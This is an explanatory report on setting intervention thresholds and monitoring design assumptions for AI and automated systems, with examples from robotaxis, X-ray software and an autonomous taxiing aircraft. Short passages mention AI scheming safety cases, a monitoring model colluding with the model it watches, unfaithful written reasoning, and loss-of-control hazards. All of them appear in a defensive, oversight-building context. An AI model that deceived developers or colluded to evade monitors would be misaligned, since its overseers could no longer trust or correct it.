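# Intervention thresholds for AI systems operating outside their validated conditions, and the design assumptions behind them

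## Operating envelopes, design assumptions and the parts of an intervention rule

An intervention threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which a person or software must restrict an AI system, switch it to a fallback or shut it down. Such thresholds exist because every approval covers only particular conditions. A developer tests a system under those conditions and argues from the results that it is safe enough there, and a regulator, a hospital or the company's own management accepts the argument. The tests give little or no evidence about other conditions. Driverless cars, aircraft, hospital software and chatbots all have this problem, but vehicle and aviation engineers have worked on it longest, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

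An imaginary driverless shuttle bus has been tested only on dry roads. It drives at up to 50 km/h, and its sensors reliably detect a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Leaving reaction time aside, its braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and μ the friction coefficient between tyre and road. With μ at 0.7, a plausible value for dry asphalt, the bus stops in 14 metres. If snow lowers μ to 0.2, the braking distance grows to 49 metres. Nothing on the bus has broken, and the software brakes as it did in the tests, but the bus can no longer stop in time for a pedestrian detected 30 metres ahead. At 30 km/h it would stop in 18 metres, so reducing its speed in snow may be a better response than switching it off.

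### Terms

The operating envelope is the set of conditions for which a developer has validated a system and an authorized person has approved it. For vehicles and aircraft, engineers record those conditions as an operational design domain (ODD), which covers factors such as road type, speed and weather. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". California's definition is also based on design. An ODD defined this way may include conditions that a company has designed for but for which it lacks good evidence.

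The robotaxi company Waymo has a real limit like the one in the snow example. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with California regulators, includes all rain, fog, speed limits and hours of the day, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the roadway. In September 2026 Waymo nevertheless opened driverless rides in Denver, which averages about 56 inches of snow a year, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. In late November the company was still testing its cars in winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

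A design assumption is a statement about the system, its users or its surroundings that must be true for the safety argument to work. The safety case sets out that argument and its evidence for a given use in a given environment. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes it as a structured argument that a system is sufficiently safe "under specified assumptions". The shuttle's safety case assumes enough grip to stop within 30 metres. Setting the braking distance to 30 metres and solving for μ gives a minimum of 0.33. If μ is lower, the argument fails regardless of the reported weather.

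An indicator is a quantity measured over a stated period and compared with a threshold to check a claim or an assumption. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, ties each indicator to one claim in the safety case, so that crossing the threshold means the claim is violated. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators, such as hard braking, can change before harm happens. Exposure is the amount of operation (hours, trips, patients) over which the indicator is measured. An intervention is any response that a rule prescribes. Drift is gradual change in the environment, the users or the system's operation that makes the old validation evidence less applicable.

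### Three events that need different signals

Snow takes the shuttle outside its operating envelope. This is detected by measuring the conditions themselves, so the written specification has to be precise enough to measure against. "Widespread" snow is too vague. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes snow as a spectrum of conditions, and somebody has to decide which part of that spectrum a sensor or forecast should report as outside the envelope.

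Now suppose the road is dry but dirt on the lens has cut the detection range to 12 metres. The shuttle is inside its envelope and a weather sensor correctly reports a dry road, but the assumption behind the approval is false. Detecting this requires checking the assumption itself, in this case by measuring the detection range.

Something like this seems to have happened in Atlanta in May 2026. More than two inches of rain fell during one rush hour, and an unoccupied Waymo car drove into a flooded road and stood there for roughly an hour. Waymo said the roads had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory (Tolomia, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*, 2026). The company told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that these alerts are only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring. If the weather terms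 of the California filing also describe the Atlanta service, heavy rain was within the operating envelope. Waymo seems to have expected its inputs together to give enough notice to keep cars away from the water, and that expectation failed. This is inferred from the company's explanation, not quoted from its safety case.

The remaining event is bad performance in ordinary conditions, in which the road is dry, the lens is clean, the tyres grip, and the shuttle still fails to brake for a pedestrian. Sensors that monitor the weather or the lens will not detect this failure, so it has to be identified from errors and near misses. A shuttle that gets through its first snowy morning without a collision may still be unsafe in snow, because it may have met no pedestrians. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots and other AI systems with bodies, warns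 that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping the signals apart. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small image-recognition model to find the runway in pictures taken during landing, and gave it three monitors. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. The second flagged images whose brightness, saturation or similar properties were unusual for the training data. (One of many design assumptions is that the training data cover the envelope.) The third looked for abnormal values inside the model as it processed the image.

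The model made errors on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. Each monitor alone caught errors on between 4% and 5% of all images, and the three together caught errors on 9.7%. The total would have been 12.7% if the monitors' catches had not overlapped, so they mostly caught different errors.

The experiment also shows how a written envelope can go unenforced. The ODD for the runway task excluded fog, but the monitor assigned to the ODD received only position and attitude data, so it could not detect the artificial fog that the researchers added to the images.

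### The six parts of a rule

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for specifying five things for every monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority that confirms or resolves the event. The survey treats resumption separately and allows it only once the condition is resolved and authority is renewed. This return condition is a sixth part of the rule. A full rule for the shuttle might read as follows, with invented figures.

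- Assumption: the tyres have enough grip to stop the bus within 30 metres.
- Signal and update rate: an estimate of friction from wheel slip, ten times a second.
- Limit: 0.33 from the braking formula, raised somewhat because the estimate is noisy.
- Response and deadline: slow to 30 km/h within three seconds.
- Authority: the on-board software slows the bus, and a duty manager decides whether to close the route.
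- Return condition: an hour of readings above the limit, then the duty manager's consent.

Real rules are often less complete, at least in public. On November 18, 2026, flooding disabled at least one Waymo car in San Francisco, and the company suspended its Bay Area service until road conditions improved and the forecast looked clear, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Five days later it paused service again at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms and after several days of talks with the city. These accounts include a signal, a response, a decision-maker and a loose return condition, but neither the Los Angeles Times nor CBS News reports a water depth or rainfall rate at which service has to stop. Without a figure, an outsider cannot tell whether the first pause came late, though Waymo's judgement may well have been sound.

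Waymo's filing includes all rain in the ODD, so rain alone could not have forced these pauses by taking the cars outside the envelope. In the same filing, Waymo reserves the right to change its operating parameters at any time, for some or all of its cars. A company can therefore tighten its own limits within an envelope that a regulator has approved. TNW points out that under the EU rules, the weather envelope is part of the approval and the company cannot change it alone.

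Limits are more useful when they are set before the data arrive, because a limit chosen afterwards can be drawn to fit whatever happened. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that after an update, a developer should show that its indicators remain within bounds declared in advance. Setting a number for the edge of the envelope still leaves other decisions to make. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives such a number for aviation but leaves the safety targets and evaluation periods to be decided separately.

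Some limits are events rather than numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) critiques Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to deceive its developers in pursuit of its own goals. It lists several events that should reopen a safety case, including a model update and a change in the scope of deployment. Without such triggers, according to the critique, a safety case "degrades silently". All these limits depend on someone having written down the assumptions, which is the first step in the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's method.

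### Within a trip and across a fleet

A monitor that intervenes during a trip has seconds or less to act. In the road tests that *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes, a safety monitor disengaged the automated driving and warned the safety driver whenever the speed exceeded 40 km/h, or the steering angle exceeded 175 degrees at more than 25.2 km/h. Rules like these are quick and easy to check, but such monitors typically report only whether a constraint is violated, as *CUBICS* (2026) notes, and do not estimate how likely a failure has become.

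That requires counting across many vehicles. The *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which BMW applied to its Personal Pilot L3 system, gives the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the stop that an automated car makes when it cannot continue. It ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The monitor inside the car may have worked correctly each time, but a rising number of stops per kilometre is still a concern, because cars that keep stopping in traffic are a hazard and because something in the development assumptions may have changed.

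The "per kilometre" measures exposure. Suppose ten shuttles cover 1,000 km a day between them, and the safety case allows one emergency stop per 10,000 km. At that rate, the fleet would expect one stop every ten days, and two stops in ten days could easily be chance. Such a count accumulates too slowly to protect passengers from today's snow, but it is well suited to detecting drift, such as a slow rise in the number of cyclists on the route.

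A single certificate can serve both timescales. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate that gives an upper bound on a system's failure rate within a defined range of conditions. An onboard monitor uses that bound as its baseline, and weather that the certificate does not cover triggers a fallback manoeuvre.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is an intervention when the assumption still holds, and a miss is a failure to intervene when it doesn't. Suppose the shuttle's friction estimate can be off by 0.05 in either direction. With the limit at 0.33, a road with a true value of 0.31 may read as 0.36, and the shuttle drives on at full speed. Raising the limit to 0.45 prevents that miss but makes the shuttle slow down on wet streets where it could have stopped in time at full speed. Moving the limit reduces one error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires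 a better sensor or, for a fleet indicator, more exposure, which takes longer to accumulate. If engineers can quantify both error rates, they can calculate a limit from a risk target. Otherwise, someone has to judge how many needless stops are acceptable to prevent one accident.

In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the three monitors together stopped about half of the model's errors. They also rejected images that the model had read correctly, and these made up 31% of the whole test set. Under the heaviest artificial fog, the monitor of image properties caught nearly every error, but it rejected about 95% of the images, so the runway detector could be used on only about 5% of them.

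Some of that 31% arguably should not count as false alarms. If the aircraft is outside the permitted approach path and the model happens to find the runway anyway, the experiment counts the rejection as a false alarm, although the envelope requires it. The researchers still judge the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

### Responses and the time left for them

The mildest response is a warning to a driver, doctor or operator. A fallback hands the task to something simpler or brings the system to a safe state. Narrowing the envelope keeps the system running, but in fewer places, at fewer times or at lower speeds. A pause stops the service until the return condition is met, and a withdrawal takes the system, or one version of it, out of use.

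Waymo has used several of these against floods. After one of its driverless cars entered a flooded lane in San Antonio in April 2026, the company recalled about 3,800 robotaxis without a finished remedy. The cars stayed on the road, but a stopgap software update restricted them in areas and at times with a heightened risk of flooding on faster roads, narrowing their operating envelope. In May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta after the storm there, and in Dallas and Houston before the storms arrived, as Tolomia reported.

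The choice among these responses depends on how much time is left. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that detection is ineffective once safe intervention has become infeasible. If the shuttle's friction monitor raises an alarm when the bus is travelling at 50 km/h on snow with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the alarm is correct but too late, because the bus needs 49 metres to stop. The limit has to be set so that the alarm comes while slowing down still helps. A remote operator couldn't help either, because the bus covers 30 metres in just over two seconds. The survey therefore leaves fast physical hazards to automatic protection and reserves people for decisions that allow time to think.

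Stopping can also be the wrong response. A robot that is supporting a person cannot simply freeze, and a car that stops in rising water is not safe. In the November flooding, a Waymo robotaxi temporarily blocked traffic at a flooded San Francisco intersection, CBS News reported. The useful response would have been to keep the car off that street, but by then it was too late. The pause at 4 a.m. the following Monday came while there was still time to keep cars off flooded streets.

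## Leveson's method: recording assumptions and planning for their failure

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015; published online in 2014) gives a general method for listing the assumptions behind an approval and deciding what to monitor. Nancy Leveson is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, and the oil company BP paid for part of the research.

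The chemical and oil industries had spent decades looking for general warning signs, such as maintenance backlogs or small leaks, that would work at any plant. Leveson thinks this produced little, perhaps because no such general signs exist. She proposes monitoring the assumptions on which engineers based a particular system's safety. Her leading indicators are signs that one of these assumptions has broken or become dangerously weak. Her examples come from refineries, aircraft and spacecraft, so the AI examples below are invented unless a source is named.

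### Origin in Army planning

Much of the vocabulary comes from assumption-based planning, which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. The Army had been planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends, but trends predict little over such a period. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from an existing plan instead. Planners list the plan's important assumptions, identify which could fail within the planning period, and prepare for those failures.

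Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the steps with a plan for a dinner date on a restaurant patio. Reserving a table is a shaping action, because it makes the assumption of a free table more likely to hold. Asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow his car on Friday is a hedging action, in case your own breaks down. A forecast of rain is a signpost. The dangerous assumptions are often unstated, such as the assumption that the guest likes seafood. Dewar suggests showing the list of assumptions to outsiders and telling them it contains every one the planners could think of, because an outsider may add one that seemed too obvious to write down.

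### The terms applied to an AI system

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to sort chest X-rays into normal and suspicious. The hospital approved the software on the assumption that a radiologist would still read every scan it labels as normal.

A shaping action keeps the assumption true. For example, the software could withhold its result until the radiologist has opened the scan. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, such as keeping enough radiologists on call to read every scan if the hospital has to switch the software off.

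Leveson uses "signpost" more narrowly than RAND does, to mean a change that the designers foresee and for which they specify a response. If the hospital plans to replace its scanner next year, the replacement is a signpost, and the response is to retest the software before the new scanner's first patient. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that model updates and changes of scope should reopen a safety case, and both fit Leveson's definition. The critique also says the safety case should state the model version, deployment context and capability thresholds beyond which it no longer holds.

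Assumption checking is meant to detect changes that nobody planned. Suppose the hospital's records show that radiologists used to spend 40 seconds on a scan marked normal and now spend five. They still open every scan, so the lock works as designed, but they have probably stopped reading the scans marked normal.

### From an assumption to an indicator

Leveson divides assumptions into three types. One is that the models used in the original design were correct. For example, the redundancy in the Deepwater Horizon oil rig's blowout preventer relied on its units failing independently, but they shared a failure mode.

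Another is that people build, operate and maintain the system as its designers assumed. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 even though TCAS was one of the safeguards. TCAS is a device that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that airlines would train pilots to obey it when it contradicted air traffic control. That assumption had not held at the airline involved for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking.

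The remaining type of assumption is that later changes will not invalidate the models. Many TCAS calculations assume no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, a density that the designers expected to remain the maximum for 20 years. Human behaviour also changes. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) expect some assumptions about how people work with AI to fail in operation, and propose repeating the assessment throughout a system's life.

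Leveson finds the assumptions with a hazard analysis called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The analyst names the accidents to prevent and the hazardous states that can lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, from the software up to managers and regulators. For each control action, the analyst asks what happens if nobody takes it, if someone takes it when it is unsafe, if it comes too early or too late, and if it stops too soon or lasts too long. Engineers add protections against the resulting scenarios, and each protection brings new assumptions. For example, a TCAS instruction could distract a pilot during take-off, so the designers let pilots switch the instructions off. They assumed that pilots would do this only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways, and somebody has to check that this assumption holds.

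Each indicator needs four entries. For the X-ray software they might look like this, with one row for each type of assumption.

| Assumption | How to check it | When | Action if it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test scans resembled this hospital's patients | Compare the software's results with radiologists' final reports | Monthly | Stop using the software and retest it on local scans |
| Radiologists read the scans marked normal | Measure viewing times | Weekly | Make radiologists record a finding before they see the software's result |
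| Scans come from a scanner type used in testing | Read the scanner type stored in the file | Every scan | Send the scan to a radiologist without the software's result |

None of the four entries is explicitly a number. In Leveson's example, a NASA safety body's reviews might become so slow that engineers start to bypass them. She says someone should find out why if review times rise significantly, but she does not say how large a rise is significant. Her method therefore helps much more with choosing what to measure than with setting the limit. It also has no separate entries for the response deadline and the responsible authority, both of which *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires, although Leveson wants responsibilities assigned elsewhere in the programme.

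### Bhopal and the power to move a limit

In 1984 methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The operating manual required a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical at a safe temperature. The plant was losing money, and the people running it switched the unit off, most likely to save money. They also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match the warmer conditions. According to Leveson, this removed any chance of an early warning that the temperature was rising.

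With the old limit, the alarm would presumably have sounded all the time, and it would have been correct, because the tank's safety depended on the chemical staying cold and that assumption had failed. The new limit may have looked sensible to the people on shift because it avoided the constant alarm. An audit two years earlier had found many of the plant's safety devices, including alarms and the gas scrubber, inoperable or inadequate, and Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone repaired them.

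Leveson gives no rule for who may change a limit, but her method seems to imply one. Raising a limit changes the safety argument, so the decision should belong to someone who can reassess that argument and does not benefit from fewer alarms. There can be good reasons to raise a limit, such as a more accurate sensor that needs less margin, but a large number of alarms is not enough, since it may mean that the assumption has failed. Tightening a limit is less dangerous in most systems, so the staff on duty should usually be able to do it without approval.

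### Whether an assumption could fail

Nobody can monitor everything, so engineers commonly estimate how likely each hazard is and drop the unlikely ones. Leveson objects that they often do this before they have worked out how the hazard could arise. She has helped to investigate many accidents in which someone had dismissed the hazard as too improbable. She instead asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, a property she calls vulnerability. If it could, it stays under consideration, and the severity of the possible harm determines its priority.

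One of her examples is the lithium-ion battery of the Boeing 787. The assumed failure rate was one in 10 million flight hours, but two failures occurred in the first 52,000 hours, about 385 times the assumed rate. At the assumed rate, the expected number of failures in that time is 52,000/10,000,000, or 0.0052. If failures occur independently, the probability of two or more is roughly 0.0052²/2, or about 1 in 74,000, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

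The example also shows an advantage of estimating likelihood. Because Boeing's estimate was numerical, two failures were enough to discredit it, whereas failures can never contradict the statement that a battery could fail.

Leveson's question also involves some judgement of likelihood. She would ignore a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is possible but very implausible, and she accepts that plausibility can reasonably be called a proxy for likelihood. She argues that choosing between "possible" and "impossible" leaves less room for error than estimating a figure such as 3.5 in 10 million. That is a fair reason to keep an assumption on the list, but it does not help to set a limit on, say, missed tumours per thousand scans. Setting that limit is hard without a probabilistic risk target. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026), a paper on healthcare, still does not emphasize probabilistic risk.

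### How many things to watch

A list of everything that could fail may be too long to use. Leveson responds to this problem by drawing on NASA's space shuttle programme. Just before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the programme was collecting 600 metrics a month, none of which helped to predict the accident. NASA then created the Independent Technical Authority, mentioned above, to keep safety decisions separate from cost and schedule. An analysis of the authority's design, using an early version of Leveson's method, produced a list of 250 risks.

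Comparing 250 risks with 600 metrics is a little misleading, because one risk may need several metrics. Her better point is that shaping and hedging actions could deal with most of the 250 without continual assessment. For example, if a lock prevents the X-ray software from showing a result before the radiologist opens the scan, an occasional test of the lock is enough, and nobody has to count unopened scans every week.

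Leveson also cites a trial at a drinking water treatment plant, where Ioannis Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA that specifies the data and sensors needed to notice a broken assumption. They identified 43 warning signs, of which 37 were new and six were already used by the plant's staff. Managers and staff considered 14 signs important enough to add to the plant's safety management system.

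So the analysis found things that experienced people had overlooked and, once shown them, wanted to monitor. The reported results include no accident counts, so it is unknown whether the plant became safer. They also omit false alarms, and staff may stop taking the 14 signs seriously if there are too many. Dewar and colleagues also had trouble testing their method, assumption-based planning. They wrote that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and proposed judging it by whether planners find it useful. Usefulness to planners is weak evidence for a method used to decide when to stop a safety-critical system.

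### Responses written in advance

Leveson wants the response to each indicator written down before the assumption fails. People tend to rationalize or ignore a warning that is stressful or conflicts with their other goals, which psychologists call defensive avoidance. A manager who sees viewing times fall sharply in the X-ray department can find a reason to wait another month. If the response is already written down, the manager only has to decide whether the limit has been crossed, and others can more easily notice a delay.

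For the same reason, she says that monitoring and action may need to be the job of an organization independent of project managers and others under conflicting pressures. But an outside body may be slow, and her NASA example shows how slow reviews can drive engineers to work around it. She also wants a regular review of the indicators. If an accident happens without warning, the organization should ask whether the right indicator was missing, unchecked or ignored.

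### Applications to AI in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent AI work uses Leveson's hazard analysis but does not go on to define a set of indicators with limits. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that the scenarios it finds can improve risk assessments even where a developer has no strong safety case. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, provide prompts for finding how people could lose control of an AI system. Negri (2026), at Amazon Robotics, has proposed combining STPA with a runtime safety supervisor for AI-driven mobile robots, but the framework is still in development.

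An airline has gone further with the indicators, though not for AI. *Introducing STAMP-Based Leading Indicators of Organizational Safety Risk to an Airline* (Braganza and Hirsch, 2025) describes a dashboard that ties each indicator to a stated assumption. For example, the airline assumes that employees are willing and able to report hazards, and it checks this through reporting rates and a survey. The dashboard is a standing item at the airline's safety review board meetings. The presentation contains only fictitious data, so it cannot show how well the indicators work.

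The closest AI counterpart is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). They used public documents to model a generic AI developer whose staff work with an AI coding agent, and applied STPA and two related methods. One hazard they identify is that the safeguards no longer match the deployed model's capabilities. They say the developer must then detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover.

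The mismatch can appear overnight, when a new model replaces the one the developer calibrated its monitors for. The replacement is an obvious signpost because the developer knows the date in advance. The mismatch can also develop over months as staff grant more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each step may be reasonable on its own, but as at Bhopal, the people adjusting the safeguards are under pressure to keep work moving.

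Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from alert to intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. They set no limits and, without operational data, could not confirm that the drift happens in practice. They also found that the public documents name someone who may expand a model's deployment but nobody who may contract it. Developers may have assigned that power internally, but if they have not, expanding a deployment, which adds risk, is easier than contracting it.

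Some developers have not even published a list of their assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this criterion because its framework acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but did not list them. The review suggests assumptions that a framework could state, such as that a model's written reasoning is faithful and that a monitoring model does not collude with the model it monitors.

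Writing such a list may be harder for AI than for aircraft. The TCAS engineers could record why they chose a maximum traffic density because they chose it themselves. A trained model may depend on some regularity in its data that no engineer chose or noticed, and nobody can write down that assumption until testing or an error reveals it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether Leveson's tools need changes for systems that developers specify through examples rather than written procedures. It also warns that people may assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis.

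## A taxiing aircraft: deriving a threshold from a risk target

In Leveson's method, somebody sets the number in each rule by judgement. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai instead calculate the number from a target for accidents and a set of test results. Both work for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center. Their example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow a runway's centreline. The figures are illustrative and are not evidence about the safety of a real aircraft, but the arithmetic is worth checking because anyone who adopts the method would repeat it with real data.

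### The aircraft and its barriers

A camera on the wing photographs the runway. The network uses the pictures to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading differs from the runway's, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. An earlier study, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), estimated the probability that the nose wheel of such an aircraft stays within two metres of the centreline.

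*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a set of slides on autonomous taxiing, describes a network trained in clear and overcast weather. Its examples of anomalies include a runway intersection without a centreline, an obscured centreline and shadows. Denney et al. also want the aircraft to avoid stopping too often, which is a reason against making every threshold as cautious as possible.

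The accident to prevent is a runway excursion. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) defines this as running off the side of the runway or taxiway, or overshooting either end, but Denney and Pai consider only the first case. The preceding hazard is straying further from the centreline than the rules allow. Its many possible causes include a controller malfunction that steers the aircraft off the line and markings that the camera cannot see.

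Denney and Pai use five barriers. Four should keep the aircraft within the allowed offset: runtime monitoring, a controller failover, redundancy and a perception failover. The perception failover disengages the neural network when the aircraft has deviated too far or for too long. If the aircraft exceeds the offset anyway, the fifth barrier, emergency braking, should stop it before it reaches the edge.

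All the figures are for an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway, at dusk, in low visibility and without crosswind. This context is a small part of the operating envelope, and other contexts need their own figures.

### From an accident target to a count

The target is at most one excursion per million taxi operations. This translates directly into an indicator that counts excursions, with a threshold of one and an exposure of a million operations. Denney and Pai then suppose that 10% of operations take place in the dusk context, so for that context they keep the threshold at one and reduce the exposure to 100,000 operations.

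This allowance is larger than it looks. Of a million operations, 100,000 take place at dusk, and the indicator allows one excursion among them. The target allows only one excursion in the whole million, which leaves none for the other 900,000. It may be reasonable to accept a higher rate in difficult conditions, but then the rate elsewhere has to be close to zero.

The approved baseline doesn't meet even this generous target. Denney and Pai estimate that, before any drift, the probability of an excursion in the dusk context is 1.6 per 100,000 operations, above the target of 1 per 100,000. They assume the baseline is acceptable because it falls in the "low" category of a risk matrix, but that category also includes 2.4 per 100,000. In a real safety case, somebody would have to resolve this conflict before approval. Otherwise, a rule that compares the estimate with the target would trigger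 intervention on the first day.

Counting excursions is also an unreliable way to detect a problem. A fleet that exactly meets the target has a 26% chance of two or more excursions in a million operations, which breaks the rule. A fleet with three times the permitted risk has a 20% chance of passing. The main disadvantage is that the count is a lagging indicator, so Denney and Pai derive further indicators for the barriers.

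### From test results to a limit on a barrier

Denney and Pai work through the example of the perception failover, whose integrity is the probability that it works when needed. Suppose engineers tested it 32 times in the dusk context and it failed eight times. Denney and Pai represent this result with a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each integrity value between 0 and 1 is. With 24 successes and eight failures, the curve is Beta(24, 8), which has a mean of 24/32, or 0.75. Its standard deviation, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, is about 0.075.

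Denney and Pai next decide what results in service would confirm that the barrier works as well as it did in the tests. They add one standard deviation to the mean and require an integrity of at least 0.825. They translate this into a rule that allows at most two failures in at least ten taxi operations.

The translation is slightly off, because eight successes in ten is 0.80. Taken strictly, the requirement would allow only one failure in ten.

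### How often the rule would be wrong

Suppose the barrier's integrity is still 0.75, the value in the approved safety case, and failures are independent. The barrier will fail an average of 2.5 times in ten operations, which is more than the rule allows. The binomial distribution gives a 47.4% chance of three or more failures, so nearly half of all checks would produce a false alarm. Over five checks of ten operations each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%.

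Now suppose the integrity has fallen to 0.60. The barrier still has a 16.7% chance of passing.

A larger sample reduces both errors. Out of 100 attempts, a barrier at 0.75 should fail about 25 times and one at 0.60 about 40 times, so a limit of 33 is about halfway between them. The table compares the rules. Its last column shows the average number of attempts needed for a barrier at 0.60 to exceed the limit if counting continues until it does.

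| Failures allowed | False alarm at integrity 0.75 | Miss at integrity 0.60 | Average attempts before an alarm at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 75.6% | 4.6% | 5 |
| 2 in 10 | 47.4% | 16.7% | 7.5 |
| 33 in 100 | 2.8% | 9.1% | 85 |

The larger sample delays intervention, and the delay may be much longer than 85 taxi operations. The aircraft needs this barrier only when the markings are obscured, which Denney and Pai expect in 5% of dusk operations. At that rate, 85 attempts take about 1,700 dusk operations, or 17,000 taxi operations of all kinds. If nearly all the risk depends on this barrier and the other barriers keep their approved integrity, the chance of an excursion during those 1,700 operations is about 4%, compared with 2.7% if this barrier had not changed.

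An operator could use both limits and respond differently to each. After three failures in ten, the operator might review the logs and return to the original settings, which causes little disruption if the alarm is false. After a 34th failure in 100, the operator might take the system out of service at dusk. Because the disruption from a false alarm depends on the response, a single false alarm rate cannot suit both responses equally well.

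### Updating the risk estimate

Next in the example, someone relaxes the failover to get aircraft off the runway sooner, so the network stays engaged for longer after the aircraft starts to deviate. Over the next ten dusk operations, the barrier fails four times by the original definition. Adding the six successes and four failures to the beta distribution's parameters updates it from Beta(24, 8) to Beta(30, 12), and the mean falls from 0.75 to 0.714.

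Denney and Pai also revise the estimate of how often the markings are obscured. They start from Beta(10, 190), which has a mean of 5%. The barrier can only have failed when the aircraft needed it, so they add four operations with obscured markings and six without, which raises the mean to 6.7%.

Together the changes raise the estimated probability of an excursion from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000. The risk category is still "low", so checking the category alone would not trigger an alarm. Denney and Pai therefore also calculate a risk ratio, the current estimate divided by the approved baseline. Here the ratio is 1.49, an increase of about half.

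These two updates are inconsistent. The barrier's update assumes that the aircraft needed the failover in all ten operations and that it succeeded in six. The other update assumes that the markings were obscured in only four. If they were obscured in four, the barrier failed every time, and its integrity should fall to 24/36, or 0.667. If they were obscured in all ten, the estimate for obscured markings should rise to 9.5%.

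Either way, the evidence of a change is stronger for the markings than for the barrier. If the markings were obscured in 5% of operations, four or more cases in ten would happen by chance about once in 1,000, whereas four or more barrier failures in ten attempts would happen 22% of the time even if the barrier had not changed. The assumption about the runway has almost certainly failed, but the updated mean barely shows it, because the prior counts as 200 operations and the new data add only ten. A separate indicator for the assumption, as Leveson recommends, would have made the failure obvious.

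The estimate for the barrier is also slow to respond to new failures, and more testing makes it slower. With 80 failures in 320 tests, the four new failures would have lowered the mean only from 0.75 to 0.745. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, which cites Denney and Pai, departs from Bayesian updating for this reason. In its simulation, a car has to detect the cones around roadworks. The monitor examines ten video frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. Confidence drops immediately after a violation and recovers slowly. Because the method gives violations extra weight, it is better suited to triggering an alarm than to calculating excursion risk. The paper also suggests acting only when a drop in confidence persists, which avoids switching back and forth but brings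 back some of the delay.

Pooling different conditions can also hide a failure. *CUBICS* tested an image-recognition model on road scenes. The model detected about 65% of the people overall and about the same share in clear daylight, but only five of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. This supports Denney and Pai's decision to give each context its own indicator, although each indicator then rests on fewer observations. The overall figure came from 24,650 observations, while the fog figure came from 22 and is therefore very uncertain.

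### From an estimate to a response

Suppose the operator also allows a larger offset from the centreline, so that emergency braking starts later. Denney and Pai put the braking barrier's integrity at 0.96 after this change, which means a 4% chance of failure. The estimated probability of an excursion rises tenfold, to about 2.4 per 10,000. If nothing else in the calculation has changed, the barrier's chance of failure must have been about 0.4% before.

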